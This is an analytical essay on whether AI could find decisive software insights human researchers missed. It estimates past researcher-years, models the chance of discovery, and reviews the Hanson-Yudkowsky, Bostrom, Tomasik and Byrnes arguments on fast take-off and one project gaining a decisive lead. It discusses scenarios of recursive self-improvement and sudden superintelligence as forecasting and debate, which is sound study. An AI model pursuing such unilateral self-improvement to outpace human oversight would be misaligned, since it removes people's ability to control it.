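# Could AI find software insights that human researchers have missed?

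## What is being asked, and how much human effort it counts

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly use AI systems to do research for the next generation of AI. This raises the question of whether such a system could find an important idea about how to build AI that human researchers have missed. The answer affects how suddenly AI might improve and whether one company or country could end up far ahead of the rest.

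Skeptics think AI is unlikely to find software insights that human researchers have missed, at least at first. People have already put a very large number of working years into looking for better ways to build AI, so a new system would be searching where many capable people have looked. Others reply that the search has been much patchier than its size suggests. They think researchers can overlook a powerful idea for a decade after the hardware to use it exists, and that an AI that found such an idea could advance very quickly.

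### How software can stand in for chips

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a set of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random numbers and feed the model text. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next, and a program measures the error and shifts the numbers very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training on trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program. Developers usually then have the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or coding problems, and the program adjusts the numbers to make the approaches that led to correct answers more likely.

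The hardware in this process is the chips, whose processing power researchers call "compute". The data is the text and the problems. The software is the rest: the architecture (how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting those numbers), the training method, and the code that runs it all. A software insight is an idea that lets the same hardware and data produce a more capable AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "software" a little more broadly, to include better data.

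If a new optimizer gets a model to the same level with half the computation, a company that adopts it can train as if it had twice the chips, without buying or powering more. Real insights are usually smaller. The optimizer Muon came out of a speedrun, a public contest to train a fixed model to a fixed score in the least time or the fewest steps. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The same gain from hardware would have required chips about 26 percent faster. Developers have since used Muon on a model with a trillion parameters.

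These gains compound into algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months, or increase it a bit more than sixfold a year. The world's stock of AI compute has grown more slowly, by 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Research and Development* (2026), an overview from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. This comparison somewhat overstates software's contribution, because some ideas bring large gains only when training uses a lot of compute. The transformer, for example, which is the architecture of nearly all current language models, helps a lot in big training runs but fairly little in small ones.

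Hardware can also advance faster than software, creating a hardware overhang, in which existing hardware could run much more capable AI if someone knew the right software. A single insight could then have a large effect right away, since nobody would have to build a factory or a data center first.

### Three questions that often get run together

The easiest of the questions to settle is whether AI can find anything at all that capable people looked for and missed. An AI proof of a famous conjecture would show that it can. But a conjecture is stated precisely and other mathematicians can check the proof, whereas nobody has a list of the better training methods left to find, and testing a candidate takes compute.

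So success in mathematics doesn't show whether AI can find ideas *about building AI* that human researchers have missed. A rediscovery test would give fairly direct evidence. In such a test, an AI has to find a method as good as a recent human one that it has not seen.

A decisive insight is a single software insight, or a very small set of them, large enough to carry an AI project far ahead of everyone else. Many real and useful improvements to AI software are far too small to do that. The 4.5-month doubling time lets us roughly convert an insight's size into a lead. Muon's speedup is worth about a month and a half of ordinary software progress. An insight that cut compute needs tenfold would be worth about 15 months, and a thousandfold cut nearly four years. These estimates assume that the gain holds up in the largest training runs and that competitors do not copy the idea in the meantime.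 The threshold for "decisive" is a judgment call, but Muon's speedup is clearly too small and a thousandfold cut is probably large enough.

Someone could consistently think that AI will find many things people missed, that some of them will be about AI, and that none will be decisive.

### How many researcher-years?

The skeptics' case depends on how much searching has already happened. The natural unit is the researcher-year, meaning one person's research work for one year or the equivalent amount of AI work. Some people speak of "millions" of researcher-years, and whether they are right depends mostly on who is counted.

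The count of human effort starts with the people who improve frontier language models, the most capable ones at any time. Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at frontier companies in the thousands. Total staff numbers give only a loose upper limit, because many employees do no research. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees when it made plans to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives staff growth rates of 1.7 times a year for OpenAI and 3 times a year for Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related work was the top hiring category at both companies.

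Our working assumption is that there are 5,000 researchers today. If their number grew 1.7-fold each year, there were 5,000/1.7 last year, 5,000/1.7² the year before, and so on, for a total of 5,000 × 1.7/0.7, or about 12,000 researcher-years. The total would be 3,000 with 2,000 researchers today and threefold growth, or about 24,000 with 10,000 researchers and 1.7-fold growth. Cunningham and Shetty use 10,000 person-years as an illustrative figure for the history of AI research, which fits this narrow group well but is far too low for the whole field.

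Machine-learning research in general is much bigger, though sources disagree about its size. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a figure of around 20,000 authors of machine-learning papers in 2019 and assumes 50,000 AI researchers at the time of writing. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a rise from 194 authors in 2000 to nearly 54,000 in 2019, or about 34 percent a year. At that rate, the yearly headcounts up to 2019 add up to about 3.9 times the 2019 headcount.

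- On the lower headcount, 20,000 × 3.9 gives 78,000 author-years up to 2019. Six more years at an average of 35,000 people add 210,000, for a total of about 290,000.
- On the higher one, 54,000 × 3.9 gives 210,000. Six more years with no growth at all add 324,000, for a total of about 530,000.

Both figures treat every author as a full-time researcher, which is generous to students with one paper.

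In a contest for rough quantitative modeling, the pseudonymous writer niplav (2025) estimated the research effort that has gone into AI as a whole since the 1950s. The estimate starts with 40 to 60 people in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field. It assumes that their number grew by 8 to 15 percent a year in ordinary times, changed by −5 to +10 percent a year in the two "AI winters" when interest and funding collapsed, and grew by 15 to 40 percent a year from 2012. The midpoints of these ranges give 50 × 1.115⁴⁴ × 1.025¹², or about 8,000 researchers in 2012. Multiplying by 1.275¹³ gives about 190,000 in 2025. Adding up every year gives roughly 930,000 researcher-years.

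niplav's own result is a range from 150,000 to 5.4 million with a mean of 1.7 million. The mean is higher than the middle-of-the-range answer because the high growth rates compound. The growth rates are guesses, so the width of that range deserves to be taken seriously. One feature of the calculation is fairly robust, however: about nine-tenths of the total falls in 2012 or later. Most of the effort that skeptics point to is less than fifteen years old.

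Publication counts offer a check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. An average of 180,000 a year gives 2.2 million papers over those twelve years. If a typical paper has four authors, and we assume each spends three months on it, each paper takes one researcher-year, for a total of 2.2 million researcher-years. But many of these papers are about applying existing AI to other subjects, not about finding better ways to build AI. The estimate also depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. The same report lists 523,000 "top AI authors and inventors" in 21 countries, excluding China. That is ten times the number of researchers that *GATE* assumes for the whole world.

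The widest count also includes neuroscience, psychology and statistics. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay arguing that intelligence has a fairly simple core, justifies including them by noting that neuroscience is an old field and has not yet found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. If an average of 50,000 people have worked in these three fields at any time since 1956, they add 50,000 × 70 = 3.5 million researcher-years, for a total of about 4.4 million. The 50,000 is only an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, since an average of 16,000 would still put the total above two million. For comparison, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds 5.3 million distinct authors of computer-science papers between 1990 and 2025, of whom 3.7 million wrote at least two.

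| Whom one counts | Working | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| People improving frontier language models | 5,000 × 2.4 | about 12,000 (3,000 to 24,000) |
| All machine-learning authors | 78,000 + 210,000, or 210,000 + 324,000 | about 290,000 to 530,000 |
| Everyone in AI since 1956 | niplav's growth rates at their midpoints, or 2.2 million papers at one researcher-year each | about 0.9 to 2.2 million |
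| AI, neuroscience, psychology and statistics | 0.9 million + 50,000 × 70 | about 4.4 million |

"Millions" is therefore accurate for the widest count. For AI alone, it is accurate only if the count includes a lot of applied work or assumes growth rates toward the high end. For language models, it is too high by a factor of about a hundred.

The right row depends on what the missing idea would be. If it is a better optimizer for language models, the narrow counts apply, because a psychologist who studied memory in 1965 would not have found it. If it is a general principle of intelligence that brains already use, the psychologist should be counted too. Even a simple idea can take a lot of work to find. Another reply to *Foom and Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work, but that discovering it took many years of research.

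Researcher-years are also a crude measure of search. In an earlier attempt to estimate the size of the field, Jonah Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted "quality-adjusted" researcher-years but found that the available figures mostly captured quantity. Research also depends on compute, which a forecasting framework from the funder Open Philanthropy tracks alongside the time spent and the number of researchers. A researcher in 1975 who had the right idea about large neural networks would have lacked the compute to test it, so a raw count gives many of the early years too much weight.

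AI could change the scale of research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty either way. This assumes AI that works at the level of an expert and costs no more to run than today's. At the bottom of that range, two million AI researchers would match the narrow count in about two days and the work of everyone in AI since 1956 in roughly a year. This comparison covers only the thinking, and they would still have to share chips for their experiments.

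### Speed and continuity

Take-off speed is how fast, in calendar time, AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. People usually expect a fast take-off because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build the next. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress caused by AI improving its own software while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

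Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Chan and colleagues reason that once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger or more able research workforce. If *r* is above 1, this more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

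Their worked example shows why a fast take-off does not need a jump. If returns to research match historical estimates, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 3.4, and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Each step is still only a doubling, and a long series of modest improvements could produce every one of them.

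A discontinuity can also happen without a fast take-off. A tenfold insight would deliver about 15 months of software progress at once, but the pace afterward might be no faster than before. Many discussions conflate discontinuity with speed. For example, Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, contrasts a "hard" take-off, in which one system rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, with a "soft" one that is distributed and continuous. This combines speed, continuity and the number of projects involved into a single distinction.

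The claim that AI could find a decisive insight is mainly about whether progress is continuous and who gets ahead. Evidence against it would make a sudden jump by a single project less likely, but progress could still be fast and smooth. A smooth overall record is also weaker evidence against sudden jumps than it seems. Cunningham and Shetty expect AI's contributions to research to come in bursts with each new generation of models, but they still expect aggregate progress to look smooth, partly because companies release new models so often and partly because each human discovery gives AI more to find.

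## The argument that human researchers would already have found it

The skeptics' case draws on several writers, most of whom wrote before today's language models existed. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A great many people have spent a long time looking for better ways to build AI.
2. They have found plenty of improvements, but nearly all of them were small.
3. Intelligence depends on many parts, so making one part much better does little until someone improves the others.
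4. A new AI would add only a little to all that searching.
5. So a new AI is unlikely to find a decisive insight soon.

Points 2 and 3 are reasons to doubt that a decisive insight exists, while points 1 and 4 are reasons to think that somebody would have found it if it did. The published arguments are mostly about whether such an insight exists. The number of researcher-years already spent matters only to people who think one might exist.

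### Few precedents for one huge insight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might leap from below human level to far above it if programmers had long missed one key insight. In an essay written in 2014 and updated until 2019, Tomasik responds by asking whether this has much precedent. As far as Tomasik knows, no single advance in AI was an astronomical improvement on earlier designs, and the same is true of most technology.

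Neural networks, the family of methods behind modern AI, are the obvious counterexample. Tomasik thinks they may have been a game-changing improvement for messy tasks like vision, but notes that they resemble older statistical methods and arrived in stages. The perceptron, a very simple network, came first, followed by networks with several layers, backpropagation (a way to work out how each number in the network should change), recurrent networks and deep networks. Tomasik guesses that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning cut error rates by about half. That can be worth a lot of money, but it is much less than the improvement of many orders of magnitude that people tend to assume in hard take-off scenarios.

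The lack of astronomical drops in error rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because a modest drop can be equivalent to a very large increase in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of compute lowers a model's error rate by 7 percent. Halving the error rate then takes about ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as much compute. An idea that halved the error rate on the same hardware would look modest if measured by error rate, as Tomasik does, but probably decisive if measured by compute saved.

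Tomasik finds the same pattern outside AI. The internet grew from many accumulated insights. Google began with one very good idea for ranking web pages, but most of its later improvements were small, and it never gained an advantage that would let it take over the software industry. The nuclear weapon comes closest to a single decisive step, but Tomasik thinks it may be an outlier. Paul Christiano, quoted by a commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, notes that this jump had a physical reason, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. Nobody knows whether intelligence has a similar gap.

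The *Critique*, an online essay from 2018, calls the one-insight scenario "grossly implausible", arguing that AI had progressed slowly but steadily for 60 years and that human intelligence is immensely complex. Another commenter objected that progress had looked "quite jumpy at times".

Tomasik also doubts that an insight could take everyone by surprise. Evolution has trouble producing systems that work only once every component is in place, so human intelligence probably developed gradually, and partial versions of general AI should work partially. Companies would turn those versions into products as soon as they were at all useful. Tomasik finds absurd Bostrom's suggestion that a system's improvement might go unnoticed until it crossed some threshold, because developers watch performance numbers constantly. This is a good argument against a jump that surprises the developers themselves,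 but a weaker one against a jump that surprises their competitors, who do not see those numbers.

Bostrom also argued that one project could outpace the world because most of the world's researchers are not working on that project's system. Tomasik answers with the example of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Tomasik roughly estimates that 15 people built it in about four years, or 60 person-years. But they used tools that millions of other people had made, and Watson was a much smaller leap than a project would need to dominate the world. Tomasik thinks a main disagreement between the two camps is over how many people such a leap would take.

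Watson seems to deserve less weight than Tomasik gives it. It shows that small teams depend on a huge stock of earlier work, but a new AI would inherit that stock too, along with everything people have added since. The skeptics' argument depends on how much work the next step takes, and on that question Watson, if anything, mildly supports the other side.

### Many small insights

In a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson made the fullest case that progress comes from many small ideas. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools, uses them to make still better tools, and keeps everything secret until it can take over most industries. He then asked what would make such a plan believable.

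The test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 saw that computers could help people build better computer tools and put together a team to do it. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have made rapid progress from there. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

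Hanson later compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to build one that is suddenly worth far more than New York, because a good city gets a lot of details right. He thinks minds are similar, with so many interdependent parts that gradual change works better than a grand redesign. In a post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson also reports that in nine years of working in AI he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

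By 2011 Hanson had added several other reasons. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. Older AI researchers tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. Many successes came when cheaper hardware let researchers run old methods with more computing power. And Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program whose architecture Yudkowsky admired, but concluded from it that AI mainly lacked knowledge. Lenat then built Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand.

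On this view, a lead would also stay small. Hanson argued that if one team has thirty insights its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, and all of these leak. A team is much more likely to get far ahead if only one insight matters and nobody else has it.

Some of this evidence has held up better than the rest. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc still did not learn fast, whereas current language models acquire their knowledge in training. Hanson was right that knowledge matters a great deal, but a general learning method proved better at acquiring it than entering it by hand. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one commenter still counts the importance of human content in Hanson's favor, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating human experts, but thinks it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the debate's questions.

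Hanson's claim is sometimes overstated. He granted that evolution's clumsiness suggests there are substantial improvements to find in the architecture of minds, but he objected that this doesn't show how easy they would be to find. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expects intelligence to progress through many small innovations, as organisms and industry do. But he also wanted to see examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that had made a large difference to a system's performance, which AI Impacts notes could change his view.

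### Bottlenecks

A different argument is that even if someone found a brilliant idea, the rest of the system would limit what it could do. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development would make programmers even ten times as productive within a decade. Brooks divided their work into the essential part, deciding exactly what a program should do and how its pieces fit together, and the accidental part, such as dealing with awkward languages and slow machines. The big past gains had come from removing accidental work.

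If an invention eliminates a share *f* of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Eliminating half the work doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires eliminating nine-tenths of it, and Brooks doubted that accidental work still took up that much of a programmer's time. By most accounts, high-level programming languages, the most powerful advance up to then, had raised productivity at least fivefold, which corresponds to eliminating at least 80 percent of the work. Brooks did expect many innovations together to bring a tenfold gain eventually.

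The philosopher David Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to algorithms in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can run faster and the others cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the software library Keras, makes the point about systems in general. In a sentence from a 2017 essay that Tomasik quotes, he argues that even if one part of a system can improve itself, the other parts will inevitably become bottlenecks. Chollet grants in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but he denies that this leads to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation.

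Some recent evidence supports this. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls that many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefits to users remain unclear. Brooks would probably have expected this, since he did not consider writing the code the hard part.

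But Brooks was writing about programmers' productivity, whereas a decisive insight would raise AI performance on given hardware, and the two can behave quite differently. Training repeats much the same computation an enormous number of times, so a better optimizer can reduce the compute needed for nearly all of it. Bottleneck arithmetic is also based on a fixed list of parts, but a new architecture might do without some of them. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that smart agents deliberately work around bottlenecks and often succeed, and that this is why the world economy did not stop growing when it ran short of some input.

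Skeptics no longer have to rely only on analogy. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates from current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is less optimistic than the historical estimates of returns to research behind the accelerating example in the previous section. But the estimate is about ordinary progress, and Naam leaves open that a breakthrough could change the picture, so it is little evidence about whether a decisive insight exists.

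### How much should a long, failed search count?

None of these writers quantifies the claim that people would already have found the insight, so the following calculation is our own illustration. Suppose that a decisive insight exists and that every researcher-year has the same small chance, λ, of finding it. Nobody knows what λ is, so we start by treating all values of λ as equally likely (a uniform prior).

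1. If the rate is λ, the chance that *N* researcher-years pass without success is e^(−λN). With a high rate, a long failure is very unlikely.
2. After *N* years of failure, we therefore give each possible rate a weight of e^(−λN). Adding up the weights over all rates from zero upward (the area under the curve) gives 1/N.
3. If the search also fails for *M* more years, each weight shrinks to e^(−λ(N+M)), and the total becomes 1/(N+M).
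4. The chance that the insight stays hidden through those *M* years is the second total divided by the first, or N/(N+M).
5. The chance that someone finds it is whatever remains: 1 − N/(N+M) = **M/(N+M)**.

The chance of success equals the new work's share of all the work, old and new. This formula closely resembles Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky explains in the reply to Chollet. Under that rule, someone who has seen only four flips of a coin, all heads, should assign a 1/6 chance to tails on the next flip.

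Now suppose *N* is one million, about the middle estimate for everyone who has worked in AI since 1956. If a new AI contributes 10,000 researcher-years, its chance of finding the insight is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1 percent. The skeptics' argument is strongest in this case. If the AI contributes a million researcher-years, the chance is 50 percent.

| Past search that counts (*N*) | *M* = 10,000 | *M* = 1 million | *M* = 10 million |
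|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (frontier language models only) | 45% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 million (everyone in AI since 1956) | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 4.4 million (AI, neuroscience, psychology and statistics) | 0.2% | 19% | 69% |

On the middle estimates, about 190,000 people worked in AI in 2025, and people have put in a total of 930,000 researcher-years so far. The formula therefore gives human researchers a 17 percent chance of finding a decisive insight in another year at the 2025 level, without any help from AI. The chance is surprisingly high because all the past work equals only about five years at that level.

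If 17 percent a year seems too high, the reason may be that the uniform prior gives a lot of initial weight to high rates. A prior that favors low rates, with weight proportional to 1/√λ, changes the probability to 1 − √(N/(N+M)). This lowers the 17 percent to 9 percent, and the 1 percent and 50 percent for a new AI to about 0.5 percent and 29 percent. The choice of prior therefore matters, but less than the choice of *N*.

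### Where the assumptions are weakest

The calculation assumes that past effort was aimed at the missing insight, but most of it was not. If only one researcher-year in a hundred was relevant, *N* falls from a million to 10,000. An AI that contributed 10,000 researcher-years would then have a 50 percent chance of finding the insight instead of 1 percent. This seems to be the weakest point in the skeptics' argument, because the large totals that make it persuasive include so much unrelated work.

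People also could not always test an idea when they thought of it. For an insight that shows its value only in large training runs, the relevant *N* is probably close to the narrow count of 12,000 researcher-years, or even lower. The chance of discovery per researcher-year would have been near zero for decades and then risen when the hardware became available.

The amount of searching done may also not grow in proportion to researcher-years. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. A million researcher-years spread over thousands of groups that duplicate each other's work may amount to a much smaller search. The same would apply to a million copies of an AI, unless they share what they learn much better than people do.

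It is harder to judge whether AI searches the way people do, and the answer could strengthen or weaken the argument. Narayanan worries that when everyone uses similar models, their ideas become more alike. A million copies of one model might have the same blind spots, so the later copies would add very little. If the model learned those blind spots from human writing, it would mostly search where people have already looked.

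Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would also face the problem of depleted ideas, because depletion is a feature of the problem being studied. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and the rest take longer. Between 1971 and 2014, for instance, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research. His argument is surely right about ideas that any researcher could find, but ideas beyond human abilities remain undiscovered however long people have searched. If an insight requires holding more details in mind at once than a person can manage, the million researcher-years are almost no evidence about an AI's chances of finding it.

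Yudkowsky disputes the underlying premise, which in its general form is that once civilization has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. He argues that the chess computer Deep Blue already showed this to be false, and that AlphaGo Zero did so more dramatically when it surpassed the whole human tradition of Go after three days of playing against itself. These examples do refute the general premise, but they are less useful as a guide to AI research, because a Go program can play a complete game with very little compute and the winner is certain. Tests of new training methods take more compute and give less conclusive results.

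Finally, the insight may not exist. The calculation assumes that it does, so the result has to be multiplied by the probability that there is something to find, given that the search so far has failed. If that probability is 20 percent, the 1 percent falls to 0.2 percent and the 50 percent to 10 percent. The arguments of Tomasik, Hanson and Brooks are reasons to choose a low probability here, though they don't make a hidden insight any harder to find if it exists. On the other hand, there might be several decisive insights. If there were ten, each with its own unknown rate, an AI that contributed 10,000 researcher-years would have about a 9 percent chance of finding at least one.

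### What a large AI workforce does to the argument

Even if we grant the skeptics every assumption, their argument only tells us how much work the search would take. How long it would take depends on how fast AI can do that work. The previous section's low estimate was that one company could run the equivalent of two million expert researchers. They would do a million researcher-years of work in six months, which would give them a 50 percent chance of finding the insight if we keep *N* at a million. With the central estimate of 20 million researchers, the same work would take 18 days.

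Experiments would slow this down. In the reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky himself guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, because they would have to rely on smaller and quicker experiments. If we apply that twentyfold loss here, two million AI researchers do the work of 100,000, and their chance in the first year is 9 percent. Twenty million do the work of a million and still reach 50 percent within the year. These numbers are very rough, but the skeptics' 1 percent clearly depends on a small AI workforce.

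Today's AI is not yet that workforce. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The study found that in October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Some critics pointed out that spending on compute had grown even faster, so it is unclear how much of the doubling came from AI's own research.

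Tomasik conceded early on that speed and copying are perhaps the strongest arguments for an AI take-off that looks rapid to people. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would match 10,000 engineers if the benefits scaled in proportion. Tomasik expected more human AI developers than that by then, but with enough hardware the AI could copy itself until its total thinking time far exceeded theirs. Hanson had argued that faster minds would bring a one-time boost rather than permanently faster growth. Tomasik replied that even a one-time boost could radically change the balance of power between humans and machines.

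Tomasik does not concede that a single project would get all the benefit. Any wealthy group close to the frontier could multiply its research in the same way, which makes it more likely that somebody finds the insight but shortens the finder's lead. Suppose one project finds it when the world's total has reached two million researcher-years, and a rival is adding a million a year. The discovery is evidence that the insight is not so hard to find. Under the same model, the rival would have a 56 percent chance of finding it independently within a year (1 − (2/3)²), even if nothing leaked.

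## The argument that a decisive insight could be overlooked for years

People who expect a hidden decisive insight mostly accept that AI researchers have worked hard for a long time. They think this is little evidence against such an insight, because most of the work went into other ideas or was done on computers too weak to test the decisive one. But they also need some reason to think the insight exists.

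### Bostrom's missing piece

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that the speed of a take-off, meaning the rate at which a system's intelligence grows, equals "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Growth can speed up because more effort goes in or because improvement gets easier.

Finding a missing insight would make AI suddenly easier to improve. If programmers had everything they needed for human-level AI except one idea, their system could stay unimpressive for years. Once somebody supplied the idea, all the earlier work would become useful at once, and the system might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. Bostrom thinks AI research could be close to such an insight without anyone knowing. AI may lack the obvious milestones of brain emulation, which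 would copy a human brain in software. Someone who had emulated a mouse brain could estimate how far they were from emulating a human one.

The hardware overhang would then make the jump bigger, because the owner of the first human-level program could run more copies of it, or run it faster, on existing computers. This would help more if the program needed little hardware. Bostrom estimates that a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power for a system that started on a PC, whereas a system that already filled a supercomputer would be far more expensive to expand. He adds that a new AI could gain a great deal by reading the internet.

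In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, participants in an online reading group on the book asked why anyone would reach human-level AI without having used these resources already. Developers of language models have largely used up both. They trained on much of the internet when the models were still quite weak, and they now spend enormous sums on chips. But a very different method that needed much less computing power would still have a large hardware overhang, because its inventor could use data centers that other people had built for language models.

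One participant also objected that a late key insight seems rare in large projects, and that Bostrom's argument would apply equally to any technology. That seems right, since Bostrom describes a possibility and gives no reason to think that intelligence is especially likely to work this way.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky does offer such a reason, based on evolution. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he pointed out that chimpanzees and humans share about 95 percent of their DNA and that their lineages split only a few million years ago. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans have science and industry. Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few final changes to a mind's design can turn it from mediocre to extremely capable.

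He illustrated a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Whether the reaction keeps growing depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9994, the reaction levels off. With 57 layers, the team reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A pile with 56 layers would have been 98 percent the same but would not have worked.

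Fermi could calculate in advance where the threshold was, but nobody can do that for intelligence. Yudkowsky cautioned that a few million years leaves time for many separate adaptations, so humans may have pulled ahead through a cascade in which each change made the next one useful. Better models of other individuals might have led to better self-models, then to language, then to politics. Such a cascade fits Hanson's picture of many small improvements about as well as it fits a single insight. Yudkowsky also allowed that the comparison might not apply at all to AI that people design.

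Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, pressed this last point. The writer Scott Alexander summarizes their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed large improvements in those abilities. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales will jump when it sets one up, but few companies make that mistake. AI developers care about nearly every useful ability, so they should make such improvements along the way.

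Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough for it, so he argued that small changes with very broad effects must be possible. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. It does seem to be decent evidence that a decisive insight could exist, but it doesn't help much in judging whether AI developers would overlook one, because evolution, unlike developers, cannot look for anything.

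### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes gives the most specific version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found and that language models lack. He thinks developers have been making up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He describes it as more or less a single learning algorithm that runs across about 100 million similar units and starts out knowing almost nothing. People use it to see, talk, do physics and run companies. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how its layers work. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody knows how to write down.

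This is good evidence that something important remains to be found, but weaker evidence that it is simple. Byrnes argues that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which is small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters worth 2 bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. That is much smaller than the parameters of a large language model, but much larger than the few thousand lines of code that can define and train one. A design could therefore fit easily in the genome and still consist of thousands of separate tricks.

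If the core exists, Byrnes expects very little to stand between its first impressive results and superintelligence:

- **Compute:** Something like one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.
- **Research:** The remaining work would take 0 to 30 person-years. A company with a thousand researchers could do 30 person-years in 11 days if it could divide the work perfectly.
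- **Time:** The whole step would take at most about two years, and possibly less than a week.

These figures leave out the search for the core itself, which Byrnes expects to be hard. He guesses that such AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He expects the final step to be short because language models became useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models cannot, it would have overcome nearly every serious obstacle. The take-off would then be sharp even if the AI did nothing to improve itself, because recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms, would be so low that ordinary human effort would be enough.

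Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he cites exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. The suitcase is a weak comparison for AI because luggage research did not receive billions of dollars a year, as AI research does.

Byrnes's comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is better. Nobody had proved it when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a problem can defeat a great many clever people and still have a fairly simple solution. But he doesn't expect language models to find the core of intelligence by themselves. He thinks they will remain research tools, in roughly the same category as search engines.

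### Restarting the count when the hardware arrives

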